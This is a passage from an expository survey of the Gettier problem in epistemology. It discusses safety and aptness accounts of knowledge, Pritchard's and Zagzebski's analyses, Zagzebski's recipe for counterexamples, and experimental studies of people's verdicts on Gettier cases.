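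This wider reading may also help with two other objections. Peter Murphy changed Kripke's barns so that all the fakes are red and some of the real barns are blue. Mary looks at a blue one. Her belief that it is a blue barn is safe, because there are no blue fakes, but her belief that it is a barn is not. If safe true belief were enough for knowledge, she would know that it was a blue barn but not that it was a barn. Avram Hiller and Ram Neta returned to Smith, who believes on good but misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford. This time he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Brown has no musical talent, so he does not win a Grammy in any nearby world, and Smith's belief is safe. But Smith has no idea whether Brown is musical, and he is right by luck.

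Pritchard could reply that Mary might easily have formed a false belief by looking at a red fake, and that Smith might easily have chosen a different claim about Brown. That would make both beliefs unsafe, as they should be. But this reply works only if looking at a red fake counts as the same way of forming a belief as looking at a blue barn, and Nozick's theory had already faced problems over what makes two methods the same.

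### How near is near?

In 2005, Juan Comesaña gave the best-known example of knowledge that seems unsafe. Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so he has Judy stand at a crossroads and tell guests to take the left road. He does not want Michael to come. If Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to another house, down the right road. One guest seriously considers dressing up as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy tells him to take the left road. Comesaña thinks the guest now knows where the party is, but he could easily have believed the same thing on Judy's word and been wrong.

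Mark McBride defends safety against this example in *Safety*, a chapter of his book *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*. By the time the guest meets Judy, he has decided not to dress as Michael, and McBride argues that in all the worlds near that moment he is not wearing the costume. McBride holds that the worlds in which the guest changes his mind again are too far away to matter. He concludes that the guest's belief is safe and that the example is an ordinary case of knowledge.

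Suppose, though, that the guest had tossed a coin to decide about the costume. McBride holds that the coin could easily have landed the other way, so the belief is unsafe, and he feels less inclined to say that the guest knows. Comesaña had considered this version and still thought it was knowledge. Once the coin has landed, it seems to settle the choice of costume as firmly as a decision does. McBride answers that whatever settles the choice must not itself be a matter of luck. But safety was supposed to explain which kind of luck prevents knowledge, and here one has to recognise that luck before deciding whether the belief is safe.

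The safety condition is hard to refute because "near" is vague. Whenever someone describes a person who knows but could have been wrong, a defender can reply that the possibility of error is not near enough. This vagueness also means that the condition makes few definite predictions in difficult cases. If we can tell whether a world is near enough only by asking whether the person knows, then we cannot use safety to decide whether the person knows. Williamson accepts this, and does not offer safety as part of a definition.

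A defender who wants to include safety in a definition of knowledge needs a measure of nearness that doesn't depend on judgments about who knows what. The rubbish chute case suggests that this is sometimes possible, since an engineer could find out how close the bag came to catching on the snag without any opinion about what Ernie knows. But it is much harder to measure how close someone came to wearing a costume.

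### Sosa's archer

Sosa himself gave up safety as a requirement for knowledge. In a 2007 book he described someone looking at a surface that appears red in apparently normal light. A joker controls both the surface and the light. He happens to be showing a red surface in white light, but he might just as easily have shown a white surface in red light, which would have looked the same. Sosa held, with some qualification, that the viewer knows the surface is red.

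Sosa replaced safety with skill. He compared a belief to an archer's shot, which can be accurate (it hits the target), adroit (the archer shoots skilfully) and apt (it hits the target because of the archer's skill). If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second gust blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hits the target due to the wind. Similarly, a belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if the believer formed it skilfully, and apt if it is true because of the believer's skill. Sosa proposed that knowledge is apt belief.

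Gettier's own cases fit the aptness account well. Smith reasons skilfully, but the misleading evidence about Jones's car is like the first gust, and Brown's presence in Barcelona is like the second. Smith's belief is true, but not because of his skill. JTB required truth and justification but no connection between them, and aptness supplies one.

Henry and the barn are more difficult, because no gust of wind interferes with Henry. He sees a real barn and recognises it with the same ability he would use anywhere else, so his belief seems to be apt. Defenders of this approach have given three replies:

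- Henry lacks the ability to recognise barns while he is in that district. Pritchard objects that people do not lose abilities so easily. A pianist playing in a room that might flood at any moment is still exercising her ordinary ability to play the piano, even though she could not play underwater.
- Henry still has the ability, but the truth of his belief is due more to luck than to the ability. This requires a reason to give luck the larger share, when Henry is looking straight at a barn and the fakes have no effect on what he sees.
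- Henry does know that he is looking at a barn. This is Sosa's own reply. He added that Henry lacks a further and better state, "reflective knowledge", which explains why people are inclined to deny that he knows.

Sosa's reply is the simplest, but it contradicts the verdict that had persuaded Goldman to abandon his causal theory.

Comesaña sees a further difficulty with the idea of skill. For Sosa, a skill is a stable tendency to form beliefs that would not easily be false in normal conditions. That is a kind of safety, and "normal" needs an explanation. As Comesaña interprets him, Sosa seems willing to accept that the normal conditions are those in which the skill produces knowledge. If so, apt belief cannot explain knowledge in simpler terms.

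### The stranger and the thermostat

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey raised a different objection, about knowledge gained from other people. In Pritchard's version, Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar city and asks the first person she meets for directions. The stranger knows the area and directs her correctly, and she believes what she hears. Most philosophers would say that she now knows the way, but the credit for her true belief seems to belong mainly to the stranger.

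Jenny does use some skill. She would not have asked someone who was obviously a tourist, and she would have doubted an answer that was shifty or absurd. But she relies mostly on trust. If knowledge requires that a belief be true mainly because of the knower's ability, Jenny doesn't know the way, and neither does anyone else who learns things like this. Loosening the requirement enough to count Jenny as knowing makes it even harder to exclude Henry, and tightening it to exclude Henry makes it harder to count Jenny.

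According to Carter's *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard once held that a safety condition was enough. He now argues that safety can't replace skill either. In his example, a man called Temp forms beliefs about a room's temperature by reading a broken thermometer whose readings fluctuate at random. Whenever he looks at it, a helper hidden in the room adjusts the heating to match the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true and as safe as beliefs can be, but he doesn't know the temperature. The helper fits the temperature to his beliefs, when his beliefs should depend on the temperature. Pritchard argues that no condition about nearby worlds can exclude this case, because such conditions only require beliefs to match the facts, and Temp's do.

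Henry's belief comes from ability but is not safe, and Temp's is safe but does not come from ability, so Pritchard requires both safety and ability. In his analysis, S knows that P if and only if S's true belief that P is safe and comes from S's relevant cognitive abilities, and S deserves a significant share of the credit for reaching the truth safely. Because the safety condition already excludes Smith, Henry and Lottie, the ability condition can be loose enough to include Jenny.

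In Pritchard's own wording, the part after "if and only if" is 30 words long, against 13 for JTB as stated earlier. But much of the length is hidden in the words "safe" and "abilities". With his explanations of those words written in, S must have a true belief that P and must also meet roughly these conditions:

1. in the nearest worlds where S forms a belief in the same way, whether about P or something else, that belief is not false, with more tolerance of error as the worlds get further away;
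2. S's belief comes from a reliable tendency to form beliefs that fits in with S's other ways of forming them; and
3. S deserves a significant share of the credit for reaching the truth safely.

Someone applying these conditions has to decide which possible worlds are near, which ways of forming a belief are the same, and how much credit is significant, whereas the definition of knowledge as justified true belief left only "justified" to explain.

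Pritchard gives a reason for the two extra conditions besides avoiding counterexamples. He draws on Edward Craig's suggestion that people first needed a concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. A good informant might be someone with a reliable ability or someone whose word will not mislead others. Usually the same people are both, but Pritchard argues that they need not be, and that this is why the concept has two parts.

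Philosophers still dispute whether the two conditions are enough. Broncano-Berrocal (2014) argues in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology* that they are not, because they don't guarantee that a known belief follows the facts, which is what Pritchard added the ability condition to do. Comparing Temp with Jenny shows the difficulty. Temp reads his thermometer carefully and has no reason to suspect that it is broken, and Jenny has no reason to suspect the stranger. Both owe most of their success to someone else, yet the analysis has to give Jenny, but not Temp, enough credit for knowledge.

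## Is there a recipe that breaks every analysis?

For thirty years after Gettier's paper, philosophers refuted each new analysis with a new story, and each story took some invention. The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argued that anyone could produce such stories to order. Her procedure, which she later called a recipe, adds the bad luck and the good luck of Gettier's cases one at a time:

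1. Imagine a false belief that meets every condition in the analysis except truth.
2. Add a fact that makes the belief true but has nothing to do with how the person meets the other conditions.

The person's belief now meets every condition of the analysis but is true only by luck. In Chisholm's case, the first step is to show the person a dog disguised as a sheep, and the second is to put a real sheep behind the hill.

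### Mary's husband

Zagzebski tried the recipe on a then-new theory. In 1993 the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga proposed replacing justification with "warrant", his name for the quality that, when a true belief has enough of it, makes the belief knowledge. On his account, a belief has warrant when the person's eyesight, memory or other faculties produced it while working properly, in surroundings that suit them, and according to a design that successfully aims at truth. Plantinga thought Gettier's problem affected only theories that tie justification to things the person can be aware of, which his own theory does not do.

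Mary has good but imperfect eyesight. She has often recognised her husband in his usual chair in the living room, from fifteen feet away in rather dim light, and has almost always been right. This time the man in the chair is her husband's brother, who looks very much like him. Mary has strong reason to think the brother is in Australia, so she believes that her husband is in the living room. Her belief is false, although her eyes are working as well as usual and nobody is trying to fool her. Now suppose her husband is sitting on the other side of the room, where she hasn't noticed him. Her belief is then true, but she doesn't know that he is there.

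Plantinga might reply that Mary's faculties must have failed slightly, since she mistook one man for another. Zagzebski accepted that Mary was perhaps a little hasty, but no hastier than on the days when she is right. If that much haste isn't enough to remove warrant, the counterexample stands. If it is, Mary doesn't know that her husband is in the room even on the days when she is right, and most people know much less than Plantinga supposed.

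### Dr Jones's diagnosis

Defeasibility theories, which require that no truth undermine the person's justification, are harder to break in this way. If P is false, that fact would undermine any justification for believing P. A theory that counts every truth as a possible defeater therefore excludes all false beliefs, so the recipe has no false belief to start from. But Zagzebski thought such theories unreasonably strong, and the story of Mrs Grabit's invented twin shows why. She aimed her next case at weaker versions, which count only evidence that the person could reasonably get.

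Dr Jones has a patient called Smith who shows every symptom of virus X. The symptoms fit no other known virus, and a blood test finds very high levels of antibodies against X. All of this evidence is true, and Dr Jones could discover no significant evidence against the diagnosis. But Smith does not have virus X. An unknown virus is causing his symptoms, and his body, unusually, has kept its antibody levels high since an infection long ago. To complete the recipe, suppose that Smith has also just caught virus X, too recently for it to cause symptoms or affect his antibodies. Dr Jones is now right that he has virus X, but the new infection played no part in producing her evidence.

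This case refutes only theories that restrict defeaters to evidence within the person's reach. Zagzebski counted Peter Klein's version among the strong theories, so she was not targeting it. On Klein's version, the truth about the unknown virus and the old infection defeats Dr Jones's justification even though she could not have discovered it.

### The argument in steps

Neither case depends much on the details of the theory under attack. Let X be whatever an analysis adds to true belief, whether that is justification, reliability, proper function or a list of several things. The analysis then claims that S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes P, and S's belief has X. The argument against it goes as follows:

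1. X does not guarantee truth, so some possible belief has X and is false.
2. If a false belief has X, the facts could have been different in a way that made the belief true by luck and left X unchanged.
3. A belief that is true by luck in this way is not knowledge.
4. So some possible belief is true and has X but is not knowledge, and the analysis is too broad.

The conclusion follows, so a defender of the analysis has to reject one of the three premises.

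The argument depends mainly on the premise about changing the facts, which is hard to deny for JTB, simple reliabilism and Plantinga's 1993 theory. Whether Mary's eyes are working properly, for example, does not depend on who is sitting in the far corner. Zagzebski also argued that the original error must be a matter of luck. If some regular feature of the situation explained it, she reasoned, the analyst could add the absence of that feature to X, and X would then guarantee truth. That last step is doubtful, because ruling out one source of error usually leaves others. But the argument does not need the original error to be lucky, as long as some false belief with X could have been true by luck.

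### Choosing an X that guarantees truth

One way out is to choose an X that no false belief can have, which philosophers call a factive condition. In 1993 Scott Sturgeon proposed that knowledge is fully justified belief and that only true beliefs are fully justified. Smith's belief about the Ford is then not fully justified, however good his evidence, and the analysis no longer needs a separate truth condition. Zagzebski observed that few philosophers had accepted this. Since then Jonathan Sutton and Clayton Littlejohn have also defended factive justification, though for other reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

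Merricks (1995), in *Warrant Entails Truth*, argued that X has to be factive. He used "warrant" for whatever makes the difference between true belief and knowledge, without assuming Plantinga's theory or any other. Suppose that Smith has a warranted but false belief that Jones owns a Ford Escort. Now suppose that everything else is the same, but seconds before Smith formed the belief, an aunt of Jones's died thousands of miles away and left him an Escort. Smith's belief is now true, but only by accident. Merricks asked how a distant death that Smith has never heard of could take away the belief's warrant. If it doesn't, the belief is true and warranted, which by definition makes it knowledge, yet Smith clearly does not know that Jones owns an Escort. Merricks concluded that no false belief is warranted.

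Merricks's argument works only for false beliefs that could have been true, which excludes beliefs in mistaken sums. He therefore considered a theorist who accepts that false beliefs can have warrant, but only when they could not possibly have been true. Few people would want this theory, because it implies that someone might be warranted in believing that two plus five equals ten, but never in believing, wrongly, that there is a dog nearby.

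The obvious worry about factive conditions is that they lead to scepticism. In *The Gettier Problem*, Church presents this worry as one half of a dilemma. If false beliefs can meet the condition, Gettier cases follow. If they cannot, people's beliefs seldom or never meet it, because their evidence hardly ever guarantees that they are right.

The worry is serious if X depends on how strong the evidence is, as Sturgeon's "full" justification did on the most natural reading. But a condition can also guarantee truth by referring to the fact that makes the belief true. On a simple causal theory, X requires that the fact that P caused the belief that P. No false belief can meet this condition, because there is no such fact to cause it, yet people meet it whenever they look at a barn and see that it is one.

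Church replies that even this condition is not really factive. He imagines a visitor to a children's museum who sees what looks like a spring in a large box. The visitor is looking at an image made by mirrors, which reflect a spring elsewhere in the same box. The belief that there is a spring in the box is true and was caused by that spring, but the visitor doesn't know it. Church adds that with the mirrors rearranged, the same kind of image could have come from a spring under the floorboards, and the belief would have been false. But then the belief would have been caused by the spring under the floor, not by the fact that there was a spring in the box, so it would not have met the condition. Church also grants, in a note, that many theories based on intellectual skill make X factive without obviously leading to scepticism.

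The museum case refutes the simple causal theory because it shows that a belief can have an X that guarantees truth and still be true by luck. JTB can also be written with such an X, by letting X be "justified and true". No false belief has this X, but Smith's belief about Barcelona has it and is true only by luck.

*50 Years of Gettier* (Church 2015) describes how Plantinga's later repairs ran into the same trouble. In 1996 Plantinga added that the person's immediate circumstances must be favourable, meaning that a belief formed there in the same way would be true in all nearby worlds. He intended this to ensure that no false belief had enough warrant for knowledge. The philosopher Thomas Crisp answered with a story about a contest to guess the number of prunes in a jar. A friend wrongly tells a contestant that the jar contains 138. The contestant's uncle, who runs the contest, has a brain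 fever and believes that the fate of the nation depends on his relative winning. He has forgotten how many prunes there were, and he empties the jar and puts back 138, the number on the contestant's entry card. The contestant's belief is now true and could not easily have been false, but he doesn't know how many prunes there are.

Church treats this as another product of Zagzebski's recipe because he thinks Plantinga's new condition still admits some false beliefs. But the actual world is one of the nearby worlds, so no false belief can meet the condition. The uncle instead changes the facts to match the contestant's belief, as the hidden helper did for Temp.

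In 2000 Plantinga tried again. He now required that no fact the person cannot detect would make the belief improbable when added to the facts the person can detect. Church could not think of any false belief that would pass this test, but many cases of knowledge fail it too. In Thad Botham's example, which resembles the story of Mrs Grabit, someone looks across the street and recognises Paul, an only child. Meanwhile, Paul's uncle in London is telling a friend that Paul's identical twin is staying with him. Plantinga's condition implies that the observer does not know it is Paul.

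### When good luck takes X away

In *Infallibilism and Gettier's Legacy* (2003), Howard-Snyder, Howard-Snyder and Feit reject the premise that the facts can always change while X stays the same. They propose that a belief has warrant only if it would not be accidentally true if it were true. They call a belief accidentally true when what makes it true is not properly related to the person's reasons for it or to the processes that produced it.

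A false belief can meet this condition. Visitors to a zoo see what looks like a zebra in the zebra enclosure and believe that a zebra is there. But the keeper accidentally poisoned the zoo's only zebra the night before and painted a mule to look like it, to avoid disappointing anyone. If there had been a zebra in the enclosure, it would have been because the keeper had not poisoned the original or had found another, and the visitors would have been looking straight at it. Their belief is false, but if it were true, it would not be true by accident.

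Suppose we now apply the recipe and hide a live zebra behind a shed in the enclosure, while the visitors keep looking at the mule. Their belief becomes true, but only by accident, so it no longer meets condition X and the recipe doesn't produce a counterexample.

Howard-Snyder and colleagues answer Merricks in the same way. If Jones has no aunt with an Escort to leave him, the most likely way for Smith's belief to be true is for Jones to own an Escort that he drives to work and that Smith has seen. Adding the aunt and her will changes that, so it can change whether the belief has warrant. A will thousands of miles away could then make a difference to Smith, which may seem odd, but most philosophers who deny that Henry knows he is looking at a barn already accept that barn fronts he has never seen affect whether he knows.

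Two of the three philosophers had presented the idea at a conference in 1996, and in *What is Knowledge?* Zagzebski agrees that it exposes an assumption in her recipe, that if a false belief can have X, an accidentally true one can too. But she objects that the condition is vague and negative, doesn't help anyone trying to gain knowledge, and seems to exist only to block counterexamples. They replied that they had offered a requirement for any theory of warrant to meet, and had not tried to define warrant or knowledge. That is a fair reply, but it means they have shown only that an analysis of this kind could escape the recipe. To supply one, they would have to explain what "properly related" means.

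Church argues that no explanation of what it is for a belief to be true for the right reasons will work, because this is a matter of degree. In his example, David is an orchid expert who can tell some 20,000 species apart. He narrows a specimen down to two similar species and, after more work, correctly identifies it as one of them. But the night before, a rival had disguised the flower as the other species, and a second rival, fooled by the disguise, had then altered it to look like its real species again. David is right largely for good reasons, since he used skill to eliminate thousands of species, but he does not know which of the two it is. Church concludes that a condition sure to exclude such cases would have to exclude every belief whose truth depends even partly on things the person could not have foreseen. That would rule out Church's own belief that he works at Hillsdale College,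 which is true partly because somebody filled in a form he had nothing to do with.

The orchid case shows how much "properly related" leaves unexplained, but the sceptical conclusion does not follow. The two disguises come between the flower and David's judgement about it, whereas the form does not come between Church and his evidence about where he works. An account of the proper relation could treat the two cases differently without counting how many of a belief's causes the person could have foreseen.

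### Accepting the lucky belief as knowledge

Someone could also accept that the recipe always produces a lucky true belief that satisfies the analysis, but deny that this is a counterexample. Zagzebski described a view of this kind, on which justification puts people in the best available position to find the truth, but that position is not very good. Plato, Spinoza, Kant and Hegel may all have been justified in believing their metaphysical theories, though most of those theories must be false. If one of them is true, some theorists might say that its author knew it. If knowledge requires so much luck anyway, Smith's luck about Barcelona is no reason to deny that he knows.

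Few philosophers have taken this position. The best-known exception is Stephen Hetherington, whose earlier articles, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Knowledge and the Gettier Problem*, questioned the judgement that people in Gettier cases lack knowledge and sometimes called it an illusion. The position is hard to accept because it implies that Dr Jones knows Smith has virus X based on symptoms and antibodies that virus X did not cause. Even so, the argument for the recipe assumes, as Gettier did, that she does not know, and gives no independent reason to think so.

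### Writing luck into the analysis

If luck is the problem, an analysis could forbid it. In 1968 the American philosopher Peter Unger proposed that a person knows that P if and only if it is not at all accidental that the person is right about P. This definition is factive, since nobody can be right about something false, and it excludes Gettier cases directly. *Getting It Right By Accident* quotes the definition and accepts it as a necessary condition, but expresses some doubt that it is sufficient.

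The difficulty is to specify which accidents count, since many kinds of luck do not prevent knowledge. Church lists several, following a classification of Pritchard's:

- It can be lucky that the thing happened at all. Eli sees a car hit a tree on a quiet street where there are hardly ever accidents, and he knows that it happened.
- It can be lucky that the person is able to know. Jones bends to tie his shoe just as a branch that would have blinded him swings past, and he still knows what he sees afterwards.
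- It can be lucky that the person has the evidence. Smith happens to pass his employer's door and overhears that he is about to lose his job.

The harmful kind of luck is luck in the belief's being true, given how the person formed it. Pritchard tried to define it by what happens in nearby worlds, but the case of Temp's thermometer showed that this was not enough. An analyst could instead define it as the kind of luck that stops a true belief from being knowledge. The analysis would then be correct but circular, because nobody could apply it without already being able to recognise knowledge. Goldman complained in 1976 that "non-accidentality" needed explaining. Zagzebski makes a similar point with the definition "justified true belief that is not a Gettier case", which no Gettier case can refute but which does not explain what knowledge is.

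### True because of virtue

Zagzebski concluded that an analysis should build in a connection between the truth of a belief and whatever else is good about it. Sosa's account of knowledge as apt belief, which is true because of the believer's skill, does this. Her own definition is that knowledge is belief arising out of acts of intellectual virtue. An intellectual virtue is a trait such as attentiveness, thoroughness or open-mindedness. It combines a motive, which usually aims at truth, with reliable success in achieving what the motive aims at. An act of intellectual virtue is one that:

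1. comes from the motive that belongs to the virtue;
2. is what people with that virtue characteristically do in the circumstances; and
3. reaches the truth because of these features.

Zagzebski modelled this on moral virtue, where she thought there were cases like Gettier's. A conscientious judge follows an impeccable procedure and convicts the wrong man. Before sentencing, somebody secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge punishes the right person. The judge is blameless and gets the outcome he wanted, but Zagzebski thought his act did not deserve the praise due to an act of justice, because his good judgement did not bring about that outcome.

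The definition requires an act of intellectual virtue to reach the truth, so no false belief can arise from one, and the recipe cannot start. The definition also correctly implies that Dr Jones does not know that Smith has virus X. Her careful work explains why she believes it, but she is right only because he was recently infected.

The definition also doesn't demand too much in ordinary cases. A person with every intellectual virtue would glance at a white wall and believe that it is white, as anyone would. She wouldn't check whether she was hallucinating, because that would be closer to paranoia than to care. Knowing also doesn't require the settled virtue, so young children can have knowledge. Zagzebski allowed that other people's virtues and helpful surroundings contribute to most knowledge, so the definition can count Jenny as knowing even though she got her directions from a stranger.

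If knowledge is defined as belief that is true because of something good in the believer, the weak point is the word "because". Zagzebski knew of no adequate account of it. Asking whether the person would still have been right in very similar circumstances is a useful test, but she denied that it gives the meaning. There are no circumstances in which a bachelor is married, yet he isn't a bachelor because he is unmarried. Zagzebski wrote in 1994 that a driver who sees a real barn among fakes does not know that it is a barn, while Sosa holds that he does. Both can appeal to this definition, so it doesn't settle disputed cases until somebody explains "because".

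Klein also pointed out that the definition may be circular, since doing what virtuous people do in the circumstances may require knowing what the circumstances are. Zagzebski left this question open. The definition does have one advantage over Unger's, in that "because" is not a special term for talking about knowledge. People judge whether an arrow hit the target because of the archer's skill, or whether a court punished the right man because of the judge's care, without first deciding whether anybody knows anything. So there is some hope of explaining "because" without using the idea of knowledge.

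### Which analyses the recipe breaks

Zagzebski's argument defeats any analysis on which knowledge is true belief plus X, provided that some false belief has X and could have been true by luck while still having X. JTB, simple reliabilism, Plantinga's 1993 theory and the weaker defeasibility theories are all of this kind. Adding another condition of the same sort doesn't help, because the longer list is just a different X. This helps explain why so many repairs failed.

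The recipe does not apply to every analysis that has failed. A false belief cannot be connected to the fact that would make it true, because there is no such fact. Nor can it be safe or apt, or track the truth in Nozick's sense. Howard-Snyder and colleagues point out that several philosophers, including Goldman and Nozick, proposed such conditions to avoid Gettier's examples. Their theories met other objections, such as the barn fronts and the melted ice, which philosophers found one at a time, without the recipe. The argument therefore leaves open whether knowledge can be defined. A definition would need a condition that no belief true by luck can meet, and that can be explained without relying on the idea of knowledge.

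## Can verdicts about invented cases be trusted?

Epistemologists have rejected each definition because of verdicts about invented people. They judged that Smith does not know about Barcelona, that the professor does know who stole the book, and that Henry does not know that he is looking at a barn. If some of these verdicts are wrong, philosophers may have thrown out a good definition or added conditions that no definition needs. For almost forty years they mostly compared their verdicts with one another's. Since 2001, researchers have also asked people who are not philosophers for their verdicts.

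### Bob and the stolen Buick

In the first of these studies, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich asked American students about this story. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He is unaware that someone recently stole the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to choose whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it. *Experimental Epistemology and “Gettier” Cases* (Turri 2017) reports that about a quarter of those with Western backgrounds chose "really knows", compared with more than half of those with East Asian or South Asian backgrounds.

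If this result was right, Gettier's verdict might be a local habit, and it would be hard to explain why anyone should prefer it to the opposite verdict. Sosa replied that the groups might not have disagreed. Readers use their own experience to fill in what a story leaves out, so students from different backgrounds may have been judging different situations.

The result was also fragile, because each of the two Asian groups had only 23 members. Thirteen of the East Asian students said that Bob knows, and the majority would have flipped if two of them had answered differently.

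Later studies mostly failed to find the cultural difference. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan gave the same story to American undergraduates in 2015 and reported none, and FORRT's catalogue entry for the original study, *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, lists theirs as a failed replication. Hamid Seyedsayamdost also failed to find it in Britain, using slightly altered materials. In these later studies, typically only about a fifth of people said that the person in the story knew.

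However, Turri counts three studies in which people with Asian backgrounds attributed knowledge significantly more often than Westerners did. One is Kim and Yuan's own, which reports the difference in a footnote.

### Paul's wife in hospital

Nearly all the early studies used English and tested people in English-speaking countries. For *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues gave translated stories to people in Brazil, India and Japan, and the English originals to Americans. In one story, Paul Jones, worried that his wife Mary has not come home from work, phones a hospital and learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. That patient is a different Mary Jones, but Paul's wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital. In a second story, Luke's colleague Victor shows him faked photographs of a holiday in Las Vegas, but a different colleague has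 secretly just been there.

After each story, the researchers asked two questions about knowledge. The first was whether the person knew. The second offered a choice between "he knows" and "he feels like he knows, but he doesn't actually know". They included the second because people sometimes use "know" to mean "feel sure", as football supporters do when they say they knew their team would lose.

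The second question came from a 2013 study by Jennifer Nagel, Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar, who found that people attributed knowledge less often in Gettier cases than in ordinary cases of justified true belief. But they put the second question only to people who had first answered that the character knew. Those people could only switch to denying knowledge, and Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman objected that this biased the result. Machery and colleagues therefore asked everybody both questions.

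Machery and colleagues collected answers from 521 people but based their main results on 245. They left out people who failed a comprehension check and anyone who thought the belief in any of the stories was unjustified, since those people were not judging a case of justified true belief. On the second question, between 65% and 95% of the people in each country denied knowledge in the Gettier cases, and the countries did not differ significantly. On the first question, only about a third of the Indian participants, who answered in Bengali, denied knowledge. They suspect this is because the Bengali verb for "know" does not always distinguish knowing from believing.

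*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, a larger follow-up by many of the same researchers, including Machery and Stich, presented the hospital story to 2,838 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages, and kept the answers of 2,230. On the second question, roughly 70% to 90% of people at every site but one denied that Paul knew, including three quarters of those in a community of Nasa people in Colombia. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel, the smallest sample in the study.

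People agreed much less on the first question. At 13 of the 24 sites, the answers did not differ clearly from an even split. In France, Italy, Iran and Lebanon, and among the Bedouins, most people said that Paul knew his wife was in hospital.

The near-universal verdict therefore depends on asking people a second question that includes an explanation of the alternative. The better explanation for this question's effect is that it excludes a loose use of "know", not that it pushes people towards denying knowledge. If it did push them, it should have the same effect on an ordinary case. The 2015 study included an ordinary case, in which Albert looks at a red table in good light, and in all four countries people denied knowledge there far less often than in the Gettier cases.

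The follow-up also tested whether people with different characteristics give different verdicts. Men and women answered alike. People who did well on a short test of reflective thinking were more likely to deny that Paul knew, and the odds of denying it were two to three times as high for the best scorers as for the worst. This is some support for philosophers who say that careful thought leads to Gettier's verdict. But more conscientious people were less likely to deny that Paul knew. If 80% of the least conscientious people denied it, about 60% of the most conscientious would. Machery and colleagues could not explain this. They argued that if there is no reason to prefer one group's verdict to the other's, we ought to suspend judgement.

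### What changes people's verdicts

Turri thinks that Gettier's stories are useless as evidence about what people think, because Gettier tells the reader what to conclude. Smith picks his place names "at random", has "no idea" where Brown is, and is right "by the sheerest coincidence". Gettier then states that Smith does not know. Experiments avoid this problem by telling a story neutrally and changing one detail at a time. Turri also says that no published study has measured how many philosophers agree with Gettier's verdict.

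In 2012, Starmans and Friedman asked people to judge a story about a piggy bank. Corey reads the date 1936 on a coin, drops it into his bank and takes a nap. While he sleeps, his roommate removes that coin. Unknown to Corey, another 1936 coin lies at the bottom of the bank, so he is still right that there is one inside. In one version, the coin he looked at was really from 1936. In the other, it was from 1938 and the date had partly rubbed off. Most people who read the first version said that Corey knows there is a 1936 coin in the bank, and most who read the second said that he only believes it. In both versions, Corey's belief is justified, and it is true because of a coin he has never seen. People's verdicts depended on whether his original evidence had been genuine.

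Smith's and Paul's evidence was misleading from the start. Jones, for example, did not own the Ford that Smith saw him driving. The distinction between genuine and misleading evidence helps explain why people deny that Smith and Paul know. It doesn't explain every case, because most people also deny that Bob knows, even though his evidence about Jill's Buick was genuine until the thief took the car.

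In 2015 Turri, Wesley Buckwalter and Peter Blouw wrote seven versions of a story in which Emma buys a stone from a shop's diamond display, puts it in her pocket and leaves believing that she has a diamond there. In the plainest version, the stone is a diamond and nothing else happens. In another, a skilled thief tries to steal it and fails. More than 80% of people said that Emma knows there is a diamond in her pocket here, about as many as in the plainest version. In a third version, the stone is a fake and the thief takes it, but Emma's grandmother had long ago sewn a real diamond into the pocket. Fewer than 20% said that Emma knows here, no more than in a version where she has only a fake in her pocket. In the other three versions, a different diamond replaced the stone in some other way, and the percentages fell in between.

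Philosophers have counted most of these stories as Gettier cases. Turri concludes that "Gettier case" is a useless category, because some of its members look to people like clear knowledge and others like clear ignorance. His conclusion is too strong for Gettier's own purpose, since one case of justified true belief without knowledge refutes JTB. But the variation matters for the later history, because philosophers often assumed that a new story deserved the same verdict as the old ones.

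### Henry's barn again

Goldman expected most people to deny that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, but in most studies they have not. In 2014 David Colaço, Buckwalter, Stich and Machery told people about Gerald, who sees a cow and also a real house in a district full of house fronts. People agreed less strongly that he knows he saw a house than that he knows he saw a cow, so the fake houses did make a difference. But on average they still agreed that he knows he saw a house.

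Turri later told people about Sarah, whose son asks her whether a building by the road is a barn. The building is the only real barn among fakes on a film set, and 83% of people said that Sarah knows it is a barn and should tell him so. When the other buildings were cheap barns made to look expensive, 94% said so, not a statistically significant difference. In another version, Sarah mistakes four fakes for barns before she comes to the real one, and people still tended to say that she knows the fifth building is a barn. But when the story mentioned no fakes and gave no other reason for her four mistakes, they tended to deny that she knows. They seem to have been judging whether Sarah is able to recognise barns, which is close to Sosa's view that knowledge comes from skill.

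Philosophers might judge such cases better than other people do, but that would not support Goldman's verdict on the barn story. When Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann asked epistemologists in 2016 about a case with the same structure, most of them attributed knowledge.

The largest study, by Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) in *Registered Replication Report*, points to a more divided result. It repeated an experiment by Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw that used a story in which Darrel correctly identifies a squirrel among many prairie dogs that look almost the same. With 98 people, they had found no significant difference between this story and one without the prairie dogs. The 2024 study tested more than 4,800 people in 19 countries and territories, and added stories about Gerald's house and a diamond that a shopper picks from among fakes. Each story had three versions. In the first there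 are no fakes nearby, in the second the person picks out the one real thing among fakes, and in the third the person mistakes a fake for the real thing. People marked their answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 60 or more as "knows" and 40 or less as "only believes".

| Percentage answering "knows" | No fakes nearby | Real thing among fakes | Mistakes a fake for the real thing |
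|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel's squirrel | 71 | 60 | 23 |
| Gerald's house | 63 | 50 | 20 |
| The shopper's diamond | 35 | 18 | 10 |
| All three stories | 57 | 43 | 18 |

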